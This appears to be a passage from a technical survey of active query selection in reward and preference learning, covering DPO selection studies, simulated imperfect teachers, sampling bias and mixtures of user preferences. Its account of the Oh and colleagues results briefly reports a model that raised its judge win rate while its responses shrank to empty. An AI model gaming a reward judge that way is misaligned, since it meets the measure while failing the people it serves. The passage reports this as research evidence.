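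In a second experiment with 3,500 answers, the best accuracy was 63.5%, for α = 1, and the baseline reached 54.9%. The paper describes this as a 14% improvement, but the difference is 8.6 percentage points, a relative improvement of about 16%. The experiment was run only once, and the baseline was less accurate than it had been with 1,400 answers. More data shouldn't normally make a reward model worse, so some of the gap may be due to chance or unstable training.

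Cercola and colleagues attribute the shift from α = 0.5 to α = 1 to exploration becoming less useful once the reward model has learned enough, but they ran each setting only once, which can't establish this. The results suggest that a simple posterior can help when the baseline is weak, but all the accuracies are close to the 50% expected from guessing. The posterior also covers only about 512 weights, although training adjusts roughly 6 million. The researchers didn't test whether the better reward models led to better responses.

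### Selection without a reward model

Some methods dispense with the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) trains the language model on the preferences themselves. It treats

β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

as the reward of response y to prompt x, where π is the probability that the model being trained gives to the response, π_ref is the probability under the original model, and β sets the scale. Suppose training has doubled the probability of response A and halved that of response B. With β = 0.1, A leads by about 0.14, and the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people prefer A 53.5% of the time.

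*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection with *online* DPO, in which the current language model generates a new pool of responses in every round. Selection had two stages, as in Muldrew and colleagues' method. The program first takes the prompts for which the language model's responses have the highest entropy, estimated as the average of −log π(y | x) over several responses. It then takes the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward.

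Neither stage measures uncertainty about what people want. A request for a poem can have thousands of plausible responses, so its entropy is high even if the model predicts people's preferences among them perfectly. The formula also sums over the words in a response, so prompts that call for long answers tend to score higher.

The second stage selects the pairs whose answers seem most predictable. With a reward difference of 3, the model assigns a 95% probability to the higher-reward response being preferred. In DPO, the size of the update is proportional to the probability that the model assigned to the opposite answer, which is 0.05 if the answer confirms the prediction and 0.95 if it contradicts it. If the prediction is well calibrated, this factor averages 0.09, compared with 0.5 for a pair with no reward difference. The update also depends on how different the two responses are, so a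 pair with a large reward difference could still change the model more than this factor suggests.

### Seventeen comparisons out of twenty-seven

Oh and colleagues trained four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion weights on three tasks, which were harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. The preferences came from automatic judges, including an older, weaker reward model (DeBERTa), a strong one (Skywork), one specialised in safety (Beaver) and three models of the GPT-5 family. Each result is an average over three runs.

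The main measure was the win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge preferred the trained model's response to the original model's. Seven standard benchmarks measured general ability, to detect models that had raised their win rate at the expense of other abilities. The table shows six of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge.

| Task | Model | Judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Benchmark change, random (points) | Benchmark change, active (points) |
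|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | Beaver | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| Harmlessness | Llama-3.2-3B | DeBERTa | 73.7% | 96.5% | −11.54 | −0.88 |
| Helpfulness | Llama-3.2-3B | Skywork | 92.5% | 72.0% | −1.56 | −0.36 |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| Instructions | Llama-3.2-3B | DeBERTa | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.11 | −9.42 |

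Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection offers little or no benefit over random selection. They suggest that pretrained models need little adjustment and that the current model's responses are varied and relevant enough for a random sample to work well.

A higher win rate did not always mean better responses. In one case, the average response from Gemma-2B trained with the Beaver judge gradually shrank from 206 characters to none, while its win rate rose from 50% to above 70%. An active method that learned faster from such a judge would have started giving empty responses sooner.

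On the harmlessness task, active selection seemed to prevent this kind of collapse in Gemma-2B. With random selection and the Beaver judge, the model's benchmark scores fell by an average of 9.55 points, with a standard deviation of 15.90. One collapse of about 28 points and two runs with almost no change would produce roughly these figures. With active selection, the standard deviation was 0.36. The pattern was similar with the DeBERTa judge.

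Oh and colleagues describe this as a possible benefit for fragile models that diminishes with stronger ones. Their results are less consistent than that, because Llama-3.2-3B shows almost the same pattern on harmlessness with DeBERTa. On the instruction task with the same judge, that model collapsed under active selection but not under random selection. With three runs per combination and perhaps one of the three collapsing, chance could explain much of this.

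Active selection was also slow. One cycle of generating responses, selecting pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. This matters more with an automatic judge, which could label many more random pairs in the extra three minutes. If a person needs five minutes for each comparison, active selection would make up for the delay by saving one answer per cycle.

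The experiments tested only one selection rule, which doesn't use a posterior over reward functions, so they provide little evidence about information gain, ensembles of heads or double Thompson sampling. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tried a single rule, two sources of data and no model above 7 billion weights. They consider it an open question whether the result holds for models with 70 billion or more.

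### Choosing small reward differences instead

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about which pairs to use. They took pairs that already had preference labels, ranked them by the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and trained on the 10% with the smallest values.

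The table shows the accuracy of the resulting reward models on RewardBench for four preference datasets.

| Dataset | Smallest differences (10%) | Random (10%) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% |

The selected pairs beat random ones on all four datasets. They also led to better language models when Qi and colleagues trained with DPO, although their win rates were only about 0.8 to 2 points higher.

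This method can't choose which questions to ask, because it needs the answers to calculate the differences. The smallest differences include negative ones, where the scoring model gave the rejected response the higher score. Suppose the model scores A above B by 2. If people chose A, the difference is 2 and the pair ranks low, but if they chose B, the difference is −2 and the pair ranks near the top. Before anyone answers, the program has only the model's scores, which put A ahead by 2. It could select pairs whose scores are close together, but that is the same as selecting predictions close to 50%, which did no better than random choice for Gleave and Irving.

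### The conflicting results side by side

The table sets out the four experiments that selected questions before seeing the answers.

| Study | Pool | Base model | Random baseline | Measure | Result of active selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | Stored pairs of summaries, 16 considered per query | Pretrained model, 417 million weights | Random stored pair | Accuracy on new human answers | No significant gain |
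| Dwaracherla and colleagues | 100 new responses per prompt from an unchanging model | Gemini Nano | Two random responses | Win rate of the best of 100 responses | Far fewer queries needed |
| Cercola and colleagues | New responses from the model in training | Pythia-70M | Two random responses | Accuracy on new automatic answers | Gain of 3.6 points over three runs and 8.6 in a single run |
| Oh and colleagues | New responses from the model in training | Four models, 1.7 to 7 billion weights | Random pairs of new responses | Win rate and benchmark scores | No consistent gain in win rate |

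New responses alone don't explain the difference, because Oh and colleagues also used them and found no consistent gain. In both positive results, the program sampled reward functions from an estimated posterior and looked for responses that might be the best. Gleave and Irving also tried a form of Thompson sampling, but it selected whichever of 16 random stored items had the highest predicted reward, so it couldn't pair two promising responses to the same prompt.

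Results also depend on the measure. A test that picks the best of 100 responses strongly favours methods that find good ones, while average accuracy on new pairs gives equal weight to comparisons between mediocre responses. The results from *Reviving The Classics* and from Zhao and Jun both favoured active selection, but their methods are mainly designed to predict preferences accurately across the pool, which is a somewhat different aim from finding the best responses.

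Automatic judges supplied the answers in every row except Gleave and Irving's. Human disagreement could therefore partly explain their negative result, but Zhao and Jun did find an advantage on human preferences. None of the four studies varied the pool, the uncertainty estimate and the measure one at a time. Running double Thompson sampling on Oh and colleagues' models and tasks would separate the effect of the selection rule from that of the regenerated pool.

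## When people's answers do not fit the assumed model

An error in the assumed answer model affects the posterior and every later choice of query. People depart from the Bradley-Terry model by making mistakes on easy questions, declining to choose, judging a clip by its last seconds, and differing in what they want.

### One mistake and the wrong b

Suppose the person in the running example cares only about clearance, so the true weights are (0, 1), and the person's real consistency is b = 1. In query 1, A is much faster but passes much closer to the furniture. The person should pick B but mistakenly picks A, which has a 12% chance of happening. The program then presents query 4, in which A is one unit slower but has four more units of clearance, and the person correctly picks A. The table shows how the outcome depends on the assumed answer model.

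| Assumed answer model | Probability of (0, 1) after the mistake | After the correct answer to query 4 | Information gain from asking query 1 again (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1 | 6.9% | 13.2% | 0.18 |
| b = 5 | 0.002% | 0.005% | 0.0004 |
| b = 5, with 10% of answers random | 2.6% | 4.8% | 0.16 |

With b = 5, the program assigns 99.3% probability to (1, 0.5). It sends the robot along the direct route, which is worth −1 to this person, when the detour is worth 1. Two correct answers to repeats of query 1 would bring the probability of (0, 1) back to about 51%. But no query in the pool, including query 1, has an expected information gain above 0.05 bits, so a stopping threshold at that level would end the querying. A learner that drew its queries at random would eventually present a similar pair and could recover.

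The last row adds Christiano and colleagues' assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time. No single answer can then change the odds between two reward functions by more than a factor of 19, which protects the true weights even though b is still wrong.

### Why selection finds the hard questions

Overestimating b also steers the program towards pairs that people can't judge, as the scores for query 2 showed. In the D-optimal example with one weight, the most useful pair at b = 5 has a reward difference of 0.48. The predicted chance of a correct answer is 92%, but a person with a true b of 1 would answer correctly only 62% of the time. The program therefore gives each of these answers too much weight.

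Some methods deliberately look for near-ties. Zhao and Jun start from the idea that these pairs are the most ambiguous and therefore the most informative. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) instead suggests that designers may need to filter out ambiguous pairs. In its experiments, rewards learned from noisier comparisons led to higher regret on a clean test set, and the results varied more. The two positions conflict only over pairs that neither the program nor the person can decide, and the program needs a good model of the person's mistakes to recognise those pairs.

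Nadagouda and colleagues model people's answers as low in confidence when the two items in a pair are nearly identical or entirely dissimilar, and two of their selection strategies apply this model to a fixed pool. Other methods identify where people's input is poor. *Asking Smarter Questions* starts from demonstrations, identifies which features they left unclear, and targets its preference queries at those features.

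Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, analyse the general problem for regression. Active learning uses its model once to choose the data and again to fit them, so a wrong model does damage twice. They split the squared error of a prediction into three parts:

(f̂ − f*)² = (f̄ − f*)² + (f̂ − f̄)² + 2(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄),

where f* is the truth, f̄ is the best prediction the chosen kind of model can make, and f̂ is the prediction learned from the data. Suppose the true value is 1 and the best available prediction is 1.2. If the data lead the model to 1.3, the squared error is 0.09. If they lead it to 1.1, the squared error is 0.01, although both predictions are 0.1 away from the best available one. So it helps to choose data that push the model in the opposite direction to its built-in error.

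Their selection score adds terms for this effect and for how well the chosen data represent the cases that matter later. In their experiments, it did better than scores based on information, representativeness or both. They did not study preferences. The program also has to estimate the direction of an error it can't observe.

### Simulated teachers with different faults

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark that tests how well reward learning works when answers are imperfect. Its simulated teachers answer from the true reward, but each has one fault.

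| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the segment with the higher total reward |
| Stochastic | Follows the Bradley-Terry model with b = 1 |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however obvious the right one is |
| Skip | Declines to answer if both segments earn very little |
| Equal | Calls the segments equal if their totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next one |

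With 50-step segments, the last ten steps get 65% of the myopic teacher's weight. The Skip and Equal thresholds rise as the robot improves, and both are 2.5 when the current policy earns an average of 25 per segment. None of the teachers models fatigue, so the benchmark can't test what happens when someone's answers get worse over a long session.

Lee and colleagues tested two methods on two simulated walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. PEBBLE lets the robot explore on its own before the first question, and PrefPPO is an updated version of the 2017 method by Christiano and colleagues. Both chose queries by ensemble disagreement. They did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers but often poorly with the Mistake and Stochastic teachers, so wrong answers did more harm than missing ones. On Quadruped, the four-legged robot, the Skip and Equal teachers were more useful than the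 Oracle, which has to name a winner however small the difference.

Lee and colleagues then compared ways of choosing queries for PEBBLE on Quadruped, running each one ten times. Choosing by disagreement or by answer entropy did better than random selection. Choosing pairs to cover the range of recorded behaviour did no better than random selection and took longer.

With the Equal teacher and 2,000 queries, selection by disagreement or entropy drew more "equal" answers than the other methods but still led to higher returns. This shows that these methods find close calls and that close calls can be useful. But "equal" accurately describes such a pair. If the teacher had to choose, the answer would be nearly random, so the result doesn't show that close calls are harmless when people can't declare a tie. The clips also came from a policy that was still learning, not from a fixed pool.

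To handle mistaken answers, Lee and colleagues trained the reward model towards a probability of 95% instead of 100% for the chosen option, which resembles the allowance for random answers in the first example. The gains were marginal with the Mistake teacher and 500 queries on the other walking robot.

### Treating every answer as certain

Assuming perfect answers can still work when the task is short. Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) deliberately make this assumption in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*. Their method, UserAlign, picks one response for one person from a fixed pool that a generative model produced.

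1. Find the weights that best fit the answers so far, and a region of other weights that fit almost as well.
2. Remove from that region all weights that contradict any answer. If none remain, keep only the best-fitting weights.
3. Take the best response under the best-fitting weights, and the response that could beat it by the most under any remaining weights.
4. Stop if that margin is small enough. Otherwise ask the person to compare the two, and return to step 1.

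A version without step 2 allows for noise and is guaranteed to find a nearly optimal response, but it narrows the region slowly. In simulations, UserAlign needed fewer comparisons than this version, even when the simulated person made mistakes according to the Bradley-Terry model.

The study also recruited 960 people online. Each chose between food suggestions or between images, either playing a described character or following their own taste. The baseline learned from random pairs. The table shows how often people preferred the final choice to the generative model's default response.

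| Task | Comparisons | Random pairs | UserAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, as a character | 10 | 78.3% | 89.2% |
| Food, own taste | 10 | 76.7% | 85.8% |
| Images, as a character | 20 | 81.5% | 90.0% |
| Images, own taste | 20 | 79.2% | 82.4% |

The standard errors are about three to four points, so the lead in the last row could be due to chance. The study also didn't test the version that allows for noise, so it doesn't show that assuming perfect answers caused the advantage.

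However, the program only needs to find one good response out of 20 or 40, and a mistake that rules out the true weights may leave others that favour the same response as the true ones. If people err 5% of the time, 60% of sessions with ten answers contain no mistakes, compared with fewer than 1% of sessions with 100 answers. Pădurean and colleagues defend the assumption only for short sessions in which people have clear, stable preferences.

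### Chosen labels are not a fair sample

Query selection can give a misleading picture of a reward model's accuracy even if every answer is accurate. Suppose a fifth of the pairs in a pool are hard. A reward model predicts 60% of the answers to hard pairs and 95% of the answers to easy ones, so its accuracy over the whole pool is 88%. If the program draws four fifths of its queries from the hard pairs, the model predicts only 67% of those answers before training on them. Using that figure as the accuracy over the whole pool would underestimate it by 21 percentage points.

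The fitted reward can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a person prefers moderate speeds, but the designer assumes a linear reward. Comparisons between slow crossings suggest a positive weight for speed, and comparisons between fast ones suggest a negative weight. If most pairs in the pool show slow crossings but most selected pairs show fast ones, the learned weight has the wrong sign for most of the pool.

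If the model is correctly specified, the ordinary Bayesian update remains correct when the program chooses the queries, because it chooses each one from earlier answers alone and the choice carries no extra information about w. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) argue in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* that the Bayesian argument depends on this condition. In the speed example, no weight is correct, so the result depends on which pairs the program asked about.

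Their remedy is to weight each answer's contribution to the training loss. With N pairs in the pool and M answers, the mth answer gets the weight

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1),

where q is the probability with which the program chose that pair from those still unasked. With a pool of 1,000 and a budget of 100, a first query that was four times as likely as under a uniform draw gets a weight of 0.32. One that was a quarter as likely gets 3.70. All the weights equal 1 if the draw is uniform, or if the budget covers the whole pool.

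The method requires every remaining pair to have some chance of selection, so the program can't always take the highest-scoring one. It can instead draw pairs with probabilities that rise with their scores, or usually take the top pair and occasionally pick one uniformly at random. The second option can make the weights so uneven that a few answers dominate the fit. If the program takes the top pair 90% of the time and draws uniformly otherwise, and the first query is not the top pair, that query counts 91 times as much as the top pair would have.

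Farquhar and colleagues found that the weights improved linear regression on data that did not follow a line. The unweighted fit was pulled towards the unusual points that selection had favoured, while the weighted fit was close to the line that the whole pool would have given.

The correction made the results slightly worse or left them about the same for an image-classification neural network with about 80,000 weights. This was also true for a second set of images, a network with dropout, and a version of the data with balanced classes.

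One proposed explanation is that two errors partly cancel. A flexible network fits its training data too closely, so its training loss is lower than its loss on new data. Selected items are harder than average, which raises the training loss. If the two effects are similar in size, removing one leaves the other with nothing to offset it. Active selection then happens to protect against overfitting.

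None of these tests used preferences, but by the same reasoning the weights should help most when a linear reward with few features is fitted to many answers, and least when a large network is trained on a few dozen answers.

### Measuring accuracy on a random sample

The case for correcting the bias is stronger when a finished model is only being evaluated on new answers, because overfitting to the training data isn't an issue then. The simplest correction is to draw the held-out pairs uniformly from the pool before active selection begins. If each method were tested on the pairs it chose, the method that found the hardest questions would look the worst. Selected pairs also give a poor estimate of b, because a person who is 88% reliable on typical pairs may be only 62% reliable on selected ones.

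A designer can sample a held-out set non-uniformly if they know each pair's chance of selection and weight the results to correct for it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, if those chances were exactly proportional to the model's loss on each item, a sample of any size would give the exact loss over the pool. Nobody knows the losses in advance, but a good estimate of them could reduce the number of labelled pairs needed for testing.

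The bias can also outlast the model. Farquhar and colleagues cite earlier work pointing out that actively collected datasets are tailored to the algorithm that selected the data, and that people often keep using a dataset after replacing the algorithm.

### When people want different things

So far we have assumed one true reward function. Suppose instead that 60% of people care only about speed, with weights (1, 0), and 40% care only about clearance, with weights (0, 1). If b = 1, about 58% of answers to query 1 will be A.

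A program that keeps one posterior over the three candidates of the running example treats this split as noise from a single person. After 29 answers for A and 21 for B, it assigns (1, 0.5) more than 100,000 times the probability of either alternative, even though nobody in the population has those weights. The posterior is narrow because one candidate fits the answers far better than the other two, and its width does not measure how much people differ.

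A posterior describes uncertainty about the weights, which shrinks as answers arrive, whereas population shares of 60% and 40% describe differences between people, which remain however many answers are collected. The two can lead to the same prediction for one answer but different predictions for the next. Suppose a program assumes that everyone has the same weights, and gives (1, 0) a probability of 60% and (0, 1) a probability of 40%. After one person picks A in query 1, the predicted chance that the next person also picks A rises from 58% to 82%. If the 60% and 40% are instead shares of a population, the chance rises to 82% only for the person who has already answered, and stays at 58% for the next person. A program therefore has to record who gave each answer, or find some other way to separate the groups.

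This matters for methods that estimate how reliable each person is. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines such estimates with a rule that favors uncertain queries, and tests the method on simulated feedback. The method can protect the learner from careless people, but in the example, someone who values clearance would often contradict the majority and could look unreliable. Repeating a question helps to distinguish such a person from a careless one. Someone with a firm minority preference would give the same answer to query 1 twice 79% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who answers at random.

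### Mixtures of reward functions

In *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) learn several linear reward functions and the share of answers each one explains. Their posterior covers both the functions' weights and these shares, so it can represent uncertainty about a varied population.

When people have different reward functions and the program doesn't know who gave each answer, pairwise comparisons may not be enough to recover those functions. Suppose half the people have a reward function R and the other half have −R. Every comparison then splits evenly, as it would if nobody had any preference. Rankings of three options distinguish the two cases, because opposite preferences make one order and its reverse more common than the other four.

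Myers and colleagues therefore ask people to rank K options. In their model, a person picks each option as the best with probability proportional to exp(R), where R is that option's reward, then chooses among the remaining options in the same way until all are ranked. They build on a proof that enough such rankings can identify up to ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋! groups, where the brackets mean rounding down. Six options are therefore enough for two groups, and eight are enough for six.

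In simulations with two groups and 15 random rankings, a model with a single reward function hardly improved, while the two-group model's error fell. The researchers then compared ways of choosing the rankings, using 1,000 recordings of a simulated lunar lander and 351 of a robot arm that places a banana on one of three shelves. Information gain needed about 35% fewer rankings than random selection on the lander, and 25% fewer on the arm, to predict answers equally well. Volume removal did worse than random selection on the lander. Information gain also produced better policies for the lander.

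Tests with people gave similar results. In the lander study, 24 participants followed instructions to land softly or to stay in the air, and the program did not know which instruction applied. Information gain needed about 35% fewer rankings than random selection. In the banana study, 13 pairs of people answered from their own preferences, and information gain needed about 10% fewer rankings.

Ranking six options takes much more effort than comparing two, so these counts aren't comparable with those in earlier experiments. The designer also has to choose the number of groups beforehand. Myers and colleagues suggest fitting the model with several numbers of groups.

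A mixture might not have helped in the crowd-worker test in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, because the answers were pairwise comparisons. Fitting a mixture can be easier when there is a record of who gave each answer. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) uses a small amount of feedback on single segments to group users with similar preferences, and tests the method's robustness with errors adapted from B-Pref.

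### A distribution for each option, or a variable for each person

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) treats differences between people as one case of *hidden context*, anything that influenced an answer but is missing from the reward model's input. Its model gives each option a distribution of utility values instead of one number. Designers can use a wide distribution as a sign of hidden context, and the system can then choose more cautiously.

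In the room with two routes, the direct route is worth 1 to the 60% who care about speed and −1 to everyone else, an average of 0.2. Suppose a third route has average speed and clearance and is worth 0 to everyone. A program that maximises the average takes the direct route, while one that avoids bad outcomes takes the third. This caution has a different purpose from the caution in offline training, because more answers wouldn't make the direct route safe for the 40% who dislike it.

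Separate distributions don't show which people like which options. The direct route and the detour both have widely spread values, but the two distributions don't show that the people who like one dislike the other. The distributions are enough to choose one cautious route for everyone, but not to choose the right route for each person.

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) addresses the second task by giving each user a latent variable z, which is a short list of numbers. All users share one reward network, which takes z as an extra input. The program trains the network on many people's comparisons, infers a new user's z from a few answers, and can choose the questions that should be most informative about z.

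In the example, z would only have to encode whether a person cares about speed or clearance. The uncertainty about z is 0.97 bits, and a single answer of A to query 1 raises the probability that the person cares about speed from 60% to 92%.

Here the distribution over z initially describes how preferences vary across the population. For a new user, it represents uncertainty about that person's preferences, and it narrows as they answer questions. The number of questions saved depends on how closely the new user resembles earlier ones. If everyone in the training data cared only about speed or only about clearance, there may be no value of z that describes a person who wants a balance of the two, and further questions would only identify the closest of the wrong values.
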